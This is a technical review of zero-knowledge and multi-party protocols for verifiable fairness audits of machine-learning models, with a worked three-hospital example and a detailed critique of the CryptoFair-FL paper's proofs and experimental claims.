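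Toreini, Mehrnezhad and van Moorsel (2023), in *Fairness as a Service (FaaS)*, build the totals from individual encrypted records. Volunteers, whom they call individual auditors, use a company's system as ordinary customers would. Each volunteer records three yes-or-no facts: whether they belong to the protected group, which decision they should have received, and which one they received. The eight possible combinations are the cells of the audit counts. A computation service adds up the encrypted answers and publishes them, with all the proofs, on a public board.

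The protocol packs eight counts into one number. With $n$ records, let $m$ be the smallest whole number for which $2^m>n$, and number the cells from 0 to 7. A record in cell $c$ is encoded as $2^{cm}$. For three records, $m$ is 2, so the values for the cells are 1, 4, 16, 64, up to 16,384. Two records in cell 3 and one in cell 7 add up to 2 × 64 + 16,384 = 16,512. In base 4, each digit of this sum is the count for one cell.

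The encryption is easiest to follow in an earlier design, which Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel (2023) describe in *Verifiable Fairness*. For each record $i$ there is a secret $x_i$ and a public value $g^{x_i}$. By multiplying and dividing the other records' public values, the owner of record $i$ can compute $g^{y_i}$, where

$$y_i=\sum_{j<i}x_j-\sum_{j>i}x_j$$

The owner then publishes $g^{x_iy_i}\,g^{p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the packed value of the record's cell. Anyone can multiply all the published numbers together. In the exponent, each product $x_ix_j$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel, as they do in secure aggregation, leaving $g^{\sum p_i}$. The journal version adds another layer of keys, so that the computation service must take part in the last step and prove that it did so correctly.

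A one-out-of-eight proof shows that each encrypted value stands for one of the eight cells without showing which. It combines eight ordinary proofs. In an ordinary proof, the prover sends an opening message, receives a random challenge and answers it. A prover who knows the challenge in advance can fake the proof. In the combined proof, the prover chooses seven of the challenges and fakes those seven proofs. All eight challenges must add up to a hash of the opening messages, so the prover cannot choose the eighth and has to answer it honestly. The faked proofs look the same as the genuine one, so they hide which cell the value stands for.

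The multiplication gives $g^S$, where $S$ is the packed total, but $S$ can't be calculated quickly from it. With 3,166 records there are about $2^{69}$ possible tables of counts, too many to try. In the earlier design, the model's owner announces the counts and anyone can check them with one calculation. The journal version suggests dividing volunteers into groups of about 20, so that each group has only 888,030 possible tables. But this publishes eight totals for every 20 people, which reveals much more about them than one set of totals for everyone.

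In tests of the journal version, a volunteer's laptop took about 15 seconds to encrypt one answer, almost 14 of them for the one-out-of-eight proof. The service's 56-core server then took 4.7 seconds per answer, mostly to check that proof. After trials with up to 100 simulated volunteers, Toreini and colleagues estimate that the server would need about 10 minutes during setup and 1.5 hours at the end for 1,000 volunteers. With 128 cells, a proof took 269 seconds to make and 69 seconds to check, or about 20 hours of checking for 1,000 people. In the earlier design, one laptop took about 15 hours to process 3,166 medical records, nearly 13 of them to prepare all eight possible encryptions of each record in advance. Both prototypes are written in Python, and optimised cryptographic libraries are much faster.

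The published formulas for the metrics wrongly divide each cell by the total number of records instead of by the size of the relevant group. For the hospitals, this would make group 1's true positive rate 62% of group 0's (390/630), when the correct figure is 88%. All eight totals are public, so anyone can redo the calculation correctly.

A more serious limit is that a well-formed answer can be false, as the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) points out. The journal version relies on the volunteers to report truthfully. It also assumes that the model's owner cannot tell volunteers from ordinary users, because an owner who could might treat the volunteers better during the audit. In the earlier design, the owner encrypts its own test results, and Toreini and colleagues assume it does this honestly. They suggest that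 someone else could supply the true outcomes to make manipulation harder.

The hospitals carry out the audit themselves, so they cannot rely on keeping it secret, but they can still use the one-out-of-eight proofs. Each hospital would make a Pedersen commitment to every patient's packed value and attach a proof. The product of these commitments is a commitment to the hospital's eight counts, which then enters the check of the network's total. Hospital 2 would have to assign each of its 1,000 patients to exactly one cell, but it could still move 240 patients from the unflagged cells to the flagged ones.

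### Proving that the committed model made the predictions

To prevent this, the hospital has to prove that each prediction follows from the patient's data. Suppose the model adds twice the number of admissions in the past year to the number of medicines, and flags patients who score 10 or more. A patient with three admissions and six medicines scores 12. The hospital commits to the 3 and the 6 as $C_1$ and $C_2$, and anyone who knows the model can compute

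$$C_1^2\,C_2=g^{12}\,h^{2r_1+r_2}$$

This is a commitment to the score. To show that the hidden prediction agrees with the score, the hospital must prove that either the prediction is 1 and the score is at least 10, or the prediction is 0 and the score is at most 9, without revealing which. Another proof connects the prediction to the patient's cell.

Most papers in this area concern companies that treat the model as a trade secret, so the proof must hide the model too. The prover then has to commit to the model's parameters and prove every multiplication. Neural networks are harder still because they repeatedly apply functions such as "replace negative numbers with zero", which a proof system built on addition and multiplication cannot express directly. The usual solution is to prove that each input and output appear together in a public table (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025,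 *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*). Proving time grows quickly with the size of the network. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) estimates that one proof takes 5.9 seconds for an image network with 62,000 parameters and 535 seconds for one with 42.5 million.

OATH, their system for auditing a company's secret model, saves time by proving only a random sample of predictions:

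1. The company commits to the model and proves that its fairness gap on a data set of the company's choice is below the limit.
2. Customers sign their queries, and the company signs its answers. For each answer, the customer sends the auditor a hash of the query, the answer and some random numbers.
3. Later, the company commits to all the queries and answers and proves that the gap among them is below the limit.
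4. The auditor has a random sample drawn from each group. For each sampled record, the company proves that the committed model gives this answer and that the record matches the customer's hash.

The sample is enough because a cheat has to falsify many records to change the gap noticeably. To shift it by $\epsilon$, the company must falsify at least a share $\epsilon/2$ of the records in one of the groups. If the auditor checks $\nu$ records per group, the probability of missing every false one is at most

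$$\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

With 3,800 records per group, a one-point shift goes undetected with a probability of about 5 in a billion. The paper gives the same figure for 1,000 records per group, but the formula gives 0.7% for that number. About 920 records per group are enough to detect a one-point shift with 99% probability. Hospital 2's false predictions affect 16% of group 1, so a check of 50 random patients from that group would miss them all about once in 6,000 audits.

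On a laptop, step 4 and the fairness proof together took about 83 minutes for 7,600 records and a logistic regression model. Most of this time was spent comparing records with hashes, so a more complex model of similar size would add little time. For large networks, proving the predictions takes most of the time. At the estimated speeds, 920 patients from each group would take about 3 hours with the network of 62,000 parameters and 11 days with the one of 42.5 million.

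Other fairness certificates cover something different from the gap that the hospitals want to measure. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree with a fair learning algorithm. The company can produce this certificate in less than two minutes, for either demographic parity or equalized odds. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* presents a certificate that anyone can check, also for decision trees. But as Franzese and colleagues point out, a dishonest company can choose training data on which fairness is easy to achieve. Such a certificate also contains no measurement on new patients.

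*FairProof* (2024) certifies individual fairness, meaning that a model treats similar people similarly, but it tests only small networks. Franzese and colleagues put its time at about four minutes per query for a network with 130 parameters. Zhong and colleagues can handle 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, but they prove only that small changes to one particular input do not change the prediction. A model can have this property for every patient and still flag one group far more often than the other.

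### FairZK: a bound instead of a measurement

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid proving predictions altogether. They calculate an upper bound on unfairness from the model's parameters and a few statistics about the population, and prove only that calculation. For logistic regression with weights $w$, the bound is

$$\tfrac14\left|\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\right|+\tfrac12\sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i$$

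Here $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two groups' averages for feature $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the largest distance between anyone's value and their own group's average. For a neural network, the calculation goes through the layers one at a time and multiplies by the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference.

With this method, a laptop took 343 seconds to prove the bound for a network with 47 million parameters. The proof was 1.2 gigabytes and took 16 seconds to check. Zhang, Dong and colleagues compare this with 115 days for OATH on a network of similar size. The 115 days is OATH's total for a service that answers a million queries, and that work produces a measured gap, along with evidence that the predictions behind it are right.

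FairZK bounds the gap in average scores, not the gap in decisions, which can be much larger. In the earlier example with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 gives a demographic parity gap of 100 percentage points.

The bound is also too loose to certify anything. Suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 2, the group averages differ by 0.1, and the most unusual person is 3 units from their group's average. The first term is 0.05, but the second is 3 because it applies the largest deviation to everybody. No gap can exceed 1, so a bound of 3.05 rules nothing out. All the bounds in the paper's experiments are above 1. One logistic regression model has a bound of 10.32 and a measured gap of 0.192, and the bounds for some neural networks are in the thousands.

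Zhang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using the number as a score for comparing models with the same design. They tested three models per design and data set, and the fairer models had lower scores. However, the scores of two of the neural networks differed by only 4%, even though their gaps were 0.095 and 0.007. They also made their models fairer with techniques inspired by the terms of the bound, so lower scores were to be expected. The experiments do not show whether the score would detect unfairness in a model trained differently.

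### Computing the predictions jointly

Hospitals can also use multi-party computation to make the predictions. They split their patients' data among several servers, as they could split their counts, and the servers run the model on the pieces. Hospital 2 then cannot report a prediction that the model did not make. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus et al., 2018) hides only users' sensitive attributes this way, and the company sees the other attributes. PrivFair, a software library that Pentyala et al. released in 2022, hides all of an investigator's test data from the company and the company's model from the investigator.

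This protection takes more work than adding counts, because the servers must exchange messages for every comparison. If the servers know the weights of a linear model, they can compute each hidden score by addition and then need one comparison per patient, or 3,000 in the example. A neural network with 1,000 internal units that replace negative numbers with zero needs about three million comparisons for the same patients. The servers must also use a protocol that detects cheating by any of them, since a protocol designed for honest-but-curious servers would let a malicious server alter the predictions.

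Zero-knowledge proofs suit the three hospitals better. The records stay where they are, each hospital can prepare its proofs at its own pace, and the auditor can choose to check only a sample. With joint computation, the servers have to process every patient, and all the medical data the model uses leaves the hospital, although in hidden form. Joint computation makes more sense if only the model's owner may see the model and outsiders supply the test data.

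### Whether the records are genuine

In both approaches, the hospital supplies the records. If it invents a patient and runs the agreed model on that record, every proof will still be valid. Franzese and colleagues assume that customers do not falsify their queries and leave enforcement to outside mechanisms, such as legal liability for false statements on a loan application. An audit of hospitals needs such mechanisms too, and cryptography can make some of them easier to use.

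An outside body that already holds part of the data could vouch for it. For example, a health insurer knows which patients each hospital discharged and which ones came back. It could publish a signed list with one hash per discharge, each covering the patient's record and a random number that prevents guessing. The hospital would then prove that its committed records match the hashes, as the company does in OATH. Because the list has a fixed length, this would also reveal whether the hospital had left out any patients. Based on OATH's timings, the comparison would probably take less than a second per record.

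A signature proves who issued a record but doesn't prove that the record is correct. It also covers only what the signer knows, and an insurer may have no information about ethnicity. The hospital may calculate some of the model's inputs itself from laboratory results or doctors' notes, and those calculations would need their own proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning concerns predictions, while data preparation remains underexplored. They also cite a framework from around 2025 for verifying the whole process, whose designers knew of no implementation.

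Spot checks can cover the remaining fields. After a hospital has committed to its records, an inspector picks some at random, has the hospital open those commitments, and compares them with the patient files. If Hospital 2 altered the records of 240 of its 800 patients in group 1, a check of 20 patients from that group would have a 0.08% chance of missing all the false records. If it altered only 90, the chance would be 9%, and the inspector would need to check about 40 patients to bring it below 1%. The inspector needs separate legal authority to read the files, because Article 4a of the EU's AI Act bars other parties from accessing data that a provider processes under that article. Spot checks also cannot reveal patients whom the hospital left off its list, so they work best with a list from outside the hospital.

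Patients could do some of the checking. They know their own ethnicity, whether they returned to hospital and whether they got a place in the follow-up programme, so they could act as the volunteers in Fairness as a Service. The hospital would not know in advance which patients would take part. But patients who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so their answers would be more useful for testing the hospital's records than for estimating the gap separately.

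A single outside figure can expose a lie. With Hospital 2's false count, the hospitals report 1,440 flagged patients in total. If the follow-up programme's accounts show only 1,200 places, the auditor knows something is wrong without seeing any hospital's own counts. Hospital 2 could avoid this contradiction by changing patients' recorded ethnicity instead of their predictions, and only a check of individual records would reveal that.

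### Whether the hospitals use the audited model

A hospital might run the committed model for the audit but use a different model or threshold to choose patients for the programme. A hash of the model file on the hospital's server does not rule this out, since the hospital may store one file and run another. The auditor has to compare the committed model's outputs with decisions that affected real patients.

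The most direct method is to attach a zero-knowledge proof to every prediction. This is practical for a small model but not for a large one, for which each proof took 535 seconds. With OATH, each customer waited about a quarter of a second for the signatures and the hash, regardless of the model, and proofs for a sample of predictions came later. The OATH paper's newer version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, emphasises that this approach certifies fairness on the data a service receives in use.

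The auditor in the hospital example could avoid even those proofs for patients who agree to show their data. All the hospitals know the model, so they can give the auditor a copy. A patient would present a signed receipt with the model's inputs and the decision, and the auditor would run the model on those inputs and check that it gives the same decision. For patients who want to keep their data private, the hospital can provide a proof instead.

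OATH's guarantee assumes that customers do not collude with the company. In a hospital, the same software may enter the patient's data and run the model. If that software also produces the receipts, the hospital can create receipts for predictions it never used. The receipt therefore has to reach someone outside the hospital, such as the patient or the insurer, and should record whether the patient was offered a place in the programme.

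If a hospital sends the auditor the hash of each prediction on the day of discharge, it cannot wait thirty days to see which patients come back and then claim to have flagged them. If it could send the hashes after those thirty days, it could report a true positive rate of 100% for both groups.

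## CryptoFair-FL: a complete protocol and how far its claims hold

CryptoFair-FL, a protocol that Ali and colleagues published in January 2026, combines Paillier encryption, threshold decryption, noise and range proofs. They present it as the first to give verifiable fairness guarantees for federated learning, and report a large drop in unfairness on hospital data. But the proofs don't establish that the encrypted counts are valid, some of the theorems don't follow from their derivations, and the drop in unfairness comes from the training method rather than the audit.

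### How the protocol works

The paper lists three algorithms: one collects the counts, one organises the additions, and one trains the model.

Each party counts its flagged and unflagged people in each of the two groups. It adds Laplace noise of scale σ to each of the four counts, encrypts the results and supplies range proofs. The aggregator multiplies the parties' ciphertexts, and the key holders jointly decrypt the four totals. Dividing each group's flagged total by its overall total gives its flagging rate, and the difference between the two rates is the demographic parity gap.

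The second algorithm arranges the additions as a binary tree. It combines Hospitals 1 and 2 first, then adds Hospital 3 at the next level. A federation of 100 parties needs seven levels. The paper calls this batched verification and claims it reduces the work for $n$ parties from order $n^2$ to order $n\log n$.

During training, the parties use a penalty that discourages a large gap and send encrypted model updates. The protocol measures the gap repeatedly and adds more noise to each result before releasing it, to stop attackers from working out people's groups from the series of results.

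### The reported results

Ali and colleagues divided each of four data sets among simulated parties. They split MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records, among 30 hospitals; the Adult census data among 50 institutions; the CelebA celebrity photographs among 40 participants; and a million synthetic records of their own among 100 institutions. On MIMIC-IV, the model predicts whether an intensive care patient will die within 48 hours, and the groups are white and non-white patients. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who died than to one who survived.

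| Training method | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 0.231 | 0.187 | 0.872 | 82.3% |
| Each party applies its own fairness limits | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.854 | 80.7% |
| CryptoFair-FL | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.857 | 81.1% |
| Fair training on pooled data | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.868 | 81.9% |

CryptoFair-FL removes 87% of the demographic parity gap and lowers AUROC by 0.015. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.039 for the remaining gap, but that range is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation over five runs. A 95% interval from those runs would be about 0.021 to 0.041, which is still below the paper's limit of 0.05. Ali and colleagues call this limit common in healthcare audits but cite no source.

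Accuracy is a poor measure of this model. According to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, the patient died in hospital in 11.6% of intensive care stays. Deaths within 48 hours are rarer, so a model that predicts survival for everyone would be right at least 88% of the time. Its demographic parity gap would be zero, so this useless model would beat every method in the table on both measures. AUROC is more informative because the same model would score only 0.5.

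The protocol's four counts leave out which patients died, so the equalized odds figures must come from direct access to the data. The algorithm Ali and colleagues list can verify only demographic parity, although they claim to verify both metrics.

In simulated attacks on the protocol, attackers guessed a binary attribute correctly 49% to 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without the defences, an attack using the published gaps succeeded 81% of the time. The abstract gives the attackers' success probability as below 0.05, which probably refers to their advantage over chance. Otherwise, attackers would be wrong more than 95% of the time and could be right just as often by reversing every guess.

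The theorem behind this defence is also unclear about whether $n$ counts hospitals or people. It sets the scale of the extra noise at $2\sqrt T/(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{inf}}\,n)$, where $T$ is the number of published gaps, and limits the attacker's success to $\frac12+\frac12\varepsilon_{\mathrm{inf}}$. Keeping success below 55% over 100 rounds would require a noise scale of 667 percentage points if $n$ counts the 30 hospitals, or about 0.26 points if it counts the 76,540 people. Only the second reading gives a usable result, but the noise then depends on the size of the whole population, even though a person in a small group has a larger effect. In a group of 40, one prediction changes the flag rate by 2.5 points, almost ten times the noise scale.

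### Problems with the data and the software

Ali and colleagues describe MIMIC-IV as 523,740 intensive care admissions of 76,540 patients. In medical papers that used version 1.0, 523,740 is the number of all hospital admissions (*A Novel Blood Inflammatory Indicator for Predicting Deterioration Risk*) and 76,540 is the number of intensive care admissions (*The association between albumin corrected anion gap and ICU mortality*). Even the larger version 3.0 has only 94,458 intensive care stays, according to PhysioNet, which distributes the data. If the experiment used only intensive care stays, it had about a seventh of the admissions that Ali and colleagues state.

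All the records come from one medical centre in Boston. Dividing them among 30 simulated hospitals can reproduce differences in the mix of patients, but not differences in how real hospitals treat patients and record data. The experiment therefore tests the method on uneven data, but not on data from 30 separate hospitals.

*CryptoFair-FL* reports CelebA results for eight subgroups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. But CelebA has no race annotations, as *FineFACE* (2024) points out, and *CryptoFair-FL* mentions only gender and age when describing the data. Ali and colleagues do not explain where the ethnicity labels came from.

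The software has a similar mismatch. The security proof relies on Paillier encryption, but according to the paper, the prototype used Microsoft SEAL for its homomorphic encryption. Microsoft's documentation for that library lists only the BFV, BGV and CKKS schemes. Either the prototype included other encryption software that the paper does not name, or the timings are for a different scheme from the one in the proof. The paper reports 12,847 lines of code but does not link to them, and its public record shows only the original January version.

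### The 488-fold speed-up

One verification round for 100 parties took 187 seconds with CryptoFair-FL and 91,472 seconds (about 25 hours) with what the paper calls naive homomorphic encryption, which is the reported 488-fold speed-up.

To add four encrypted counts from 100 parties, the aggregator needs 99 multiplications per count, or 396 in total. An ordinary computer can do these in well under a second, so they don't explain why the baseline is slow. A tree needs the same number of multiplications. In the paper's own proof, the operations across all levels of the tree total an amount proportional to $n$, before verification raises it to $n\log n$.

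The baseline takes about 9 seconds per ordered pair of parties, whether there are 10 parties or 100. This would fit a design in which every party checks every other party's proofs, but the paper does not describe such a design. It would also be easy to improve without a tree, because the parties could post their proofs on a public board for the auditor to check once. The 187 seconds may be a realistic time for a single audit, but the 488-fold speedup is mostly due to the choice of baseline.

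The abstract also puts the computational overhead at 2.3 times that of ordinary federated learning. The body of the paper uses this figure for communication. In a test with 50 parties, each round transferred 10.8 gigabytes, compared with 4.7 for ordinary federated learning. CryptoFair-FL also needed 106 rounds instead of 100, so total communication was 2.4 times as high. The tables contain no total training times, so they don't support any figure for computational overhead.

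### Range proofs for one number, encryption of another

In the first algorithm, a party proves that its raw count lies in the permitted range, but it encrypts the noisy count, and only the noisy count enters the total. No proof connects the two. Hospital 2 could therefore give a valid proof that 160 is between 0 and 800, then encrypt 5,000 and attribute the difference to noise.

To prevent this, the hospital needs the separate range proofs for count and noise described earlier, plus a proof that the ciphertext contains their sum.

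The paper says that each level of the tree includes verification, but does not specify what the parties prove about a partial sum or who checks the proof. A parent node could, for example, replace the sum of two ciphertexts with a fresh encryption of any number. If all the original ciphertexts are public, anyone can detect this by multiplying them, but then the tree is unnecessary.

The complexity proof also includes a threshold decryption at every level. If this means the key holders decrypt the partial sums, they learn the noisy total for Hospitals 1 and 2 before Hospital 3's counts are added. Hospital 1 could then subtract its own contribution to get Hospital 2's noisy count. A safe version would decrypt only the final total.

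Another proposition extends the tree to the $2^K$ groups defined by $K$ yes-or-no attributes. The paper states that communication grows only in proportion to $K$ and that all error comes from noise, but does not explain how this is possible. Counting each attribute separately cannot achieve it. Without noise, the error should be zero, but in the earlier example with sex and ethnicity, separate counts would still miss a 20-point gap.

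These gaps matter for the paper's claim of security against malicious parties. Its limitations section assumes a semi-trusted coordinator and an honest majority of participants, and leaves protection against arbitrary behaviour to future work. That section describes the protocol more accurately than the security claim does, although an honest majority does not help if a single party can change the total by encrypting an impossible count.

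### The accuracy theorem loses the number of parties

Each party adds its own noise, so the error in the total grows with the number of parties. The appendix takes this into account. For a smaller group of $n_{\min}$ people and a failure probability $\beta$, it first derives the error bound

$$\frac{2\sigma\sqrt{n/\beta}}{n_{\min}}$$

The theorem in the main text gives a different bound:

$$\frac{4\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(4/\beta)}}{n_{\min}}$$

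Ali and colleagues attribute the change to a tighter bound on the distribution's tails. Such a bound can replace $\sqrt{1/\beta}$ with a logarithm, but it cannot remove $\sqrt n$, which comes from the amount of noise.

Suppose 100 parties together have 1,500 people in each group, and each party adds noise of scale 2. The error then has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so it exceeds 1.6 points more than half the time. Under the theorem, this should happen at most 5% of the time. With three hospitals, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and the bound holds because its constant is loose. At the same 5% failure probability, the bound stops holding at about ten parties, and all four data sets have more parties than that.

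### The privacy theorem divides by too much

The appendix derives the total privacy loss over $T$ rounds in two stages. From the noise of a single party, it gets

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}+\frac{2T}{\sigma^2}$$

It then says that the combined noise of $n$ parties has scale $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and concludes that

$$\varepsilon=\frac{4\sqrt{2T\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sigma n}+\frac{4T}{(\sigma n)^2}$$

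The sum of $n$ independent draws has a standard deviation $\sqrt n$ times larger than one draw, not $\sqrt n$ times smaller. An average of the draws does have a standard deviation $\sqrt n$ times smaller, but one person also changes an average of $n$ counts by only $1/n$. In both cases, the noise grows by a factor of $\sqrt n$ relative to one person's effect. If the attacker knows none of the parties' noise, this would justify dividing the main term by about $\sqrt n$, but not by $n$. With 100 parties, noise of scale 2 and 100 rounds, the theorem gives ε = 1.1, but the noise actually provides about ε = 1.5.

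The paper also defines neighboring datasets inconsistently. Its privacy proof adds or removes one record, while its lower-bound proof moves one person from one group to the other. With the same noise, the second definition doubles the ε of a single round.

CryptoFair-FL's main privacy guarantee is ε = 0.5 with δ = 10⁻⁶, but the paper does not make clear whether this covers one verification round or all of them. If it covers only one, 100 rounds on the same people could add up to ε = 50, as in the earlier example.

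If the guarantee covers all the rounds, the amount of noise depends on the doubtful division by $n$. For 30 hospitals and 100 rounds, the formula before the division requires each hospital to add noise of scale 109, and the final formula requires about 14. If the hospitals used all 76,540 intensive care stays and the two groups were equally large, the smaller scale would give the measured gap a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The larger scale would give it 3.1 points, as much as the entire gap the paper reports after training. The paper doesn't state the σ used in its experiments, so a reader cannot tell which guarantee they provided, if either.

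### The lower bound on ε

Ali and colleagues also state a limit that applies to every private fairness audit. To measure the gap to within a tolerance τ, they say, an audit needs at least

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{2}{\tau\,n_{\min}}$$

For 1,500 people per group and a tolerance of 5 points, this is 0.027. The general form is plausible because an audit of smaller groups, or a more precise one, must reveal more about each person.

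The proof, however, assumes that τ is less than $1/n_{\min}$, the effect of one person on the smaller group's rate. For a group of 1,500 people, τ must be below 0.07 percentage points, so the proof does not apply to a tolerance of 5 points. In the range it does cover, the bound is always above 2, so it does not apply to a protocol with ε = 0.5 either. Its last step also wrongly implies that an attacker who can distinguish two data sets more reliably needs a smaller ε, when a smaller ε makes the data sets harder to distinguish.

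A different argument gives a similar bound. Two data sets with 1,500 people per group, one with no gap and one with a gap just above 10 points, can differ in as few as 151 predictions. An audit accurate to within 5 points must report less than 5 for the first and more than 5 for the second. If it succeeds 95% of the time, a result below 5 is at least 19 times as likely for the first data set as for the second. Changing one prediction can alter that probability by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so 151 changes can alter it by at most $e^{151\varepsilon}$. This factor must be at least 19, so ε must be at least 0.0195. The calculation sets δ to zero, but it works for realistic tolerances and confirms that the required ε is roughly proportional to $1/(\tau\,n_{\min})$.

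The paper describes its protocol as near-optimal and reports that measurements match the theory within 20%. But the protocol's error grows with $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of parties, while the lower bound doesn't depend on $n$. With 100 parties, the error is ten times as large as it would be with a single draw of noise in each total. The parties could avoid most of this increase by each adding a share of one draw, but this would weaken their protection against collusion.

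### Where the smaller gap comes from

Training with a fairness penalty reduced the fairness gap from 0.231 to 0.031. Encryption hides the numbers used in training but does not make the model fairer, and noise makes the measured gap less precise. The comparison with fair training on pooled data supports this, because that method reaches a smaller gap without any cryptography.

The private measurements may still help training. Parties that apply fairness limits separately still have a gap of 0.142, and a shared measurement could reveal disparities that none of them can see locally. To test this, Ali and colleagues would have to run the same training with the same penalty three times: with an exact unencrypted gap, with a noisy unencrypted gap, and with the full protocol. Comparing the first two runs would show the effect of noise, and comparing the last two would show whether encryption changes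 anything besides running time. The paper compares CryptoFair-FL with secure aggregation in a communication test, but reports no fairness results for such a comparison.

The final measurement from training also cannot replace an audit on new patients, because the penalty adjusts the model to make that measurement small. Ali and colleagues say the protocol satisfies the duty in Article 10 of the AI Act to examine training data for bias, but counts of a model's predictions do not show how the training data were collected or labelled.

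The paper's experiments therefore support only the claim that, in simulations, penalised federated training can greatly reduce a demographic parity gap with a small loss in AUROC. The paper also correctly identifies components that a private audit needs. It does not establish that an outsider can verify the result, or that the stated privacy and accuracy guarantees hold at the same time.

### What a repaired protocol would specify

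*SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning, treats verifiability as a collection of claims that the parties and the aggregator make and that particular verifiers check. Applied to the three hospitals, this approach requires the protocol to state who proves what at each step:

1. Before the audit, the hospitals sign a commitment to the model and thresholds. They agree with the auditor on fresh patients, the metric, the list of participants and the total ε for everything they will publish, including whether ε covers adding a record or replacing one.
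2. Each hospital commits to its patient records and proves that the agreed model made the predictions and that the records produce its committed counts. An outside list and spot checks provide evidence that the records are genuine.
3. Each hospital commits to its noise separately. It proves that the noise is within the permitted range and that its ciphertext contains the committed count plus the committed noise. If the auditor needs assurance that the noise is random, the hospitals must generate it jointly.
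4. The hospitals publish their ciphertexts, and the auditor multiplies them. The key holders decrypt only this product, and each proves that it used its key share correctly.
5. The auditor calculates the gap and compares it with the agreed limit, allowing for both sampling error and the noise of all three hospitals.

The auditor can do the multiplication in step 4 without a tree, even with 100 parties. Step 2 takes most of the computation, and the amount depends on the model and the number of patients rather than on the encryption of the totals.
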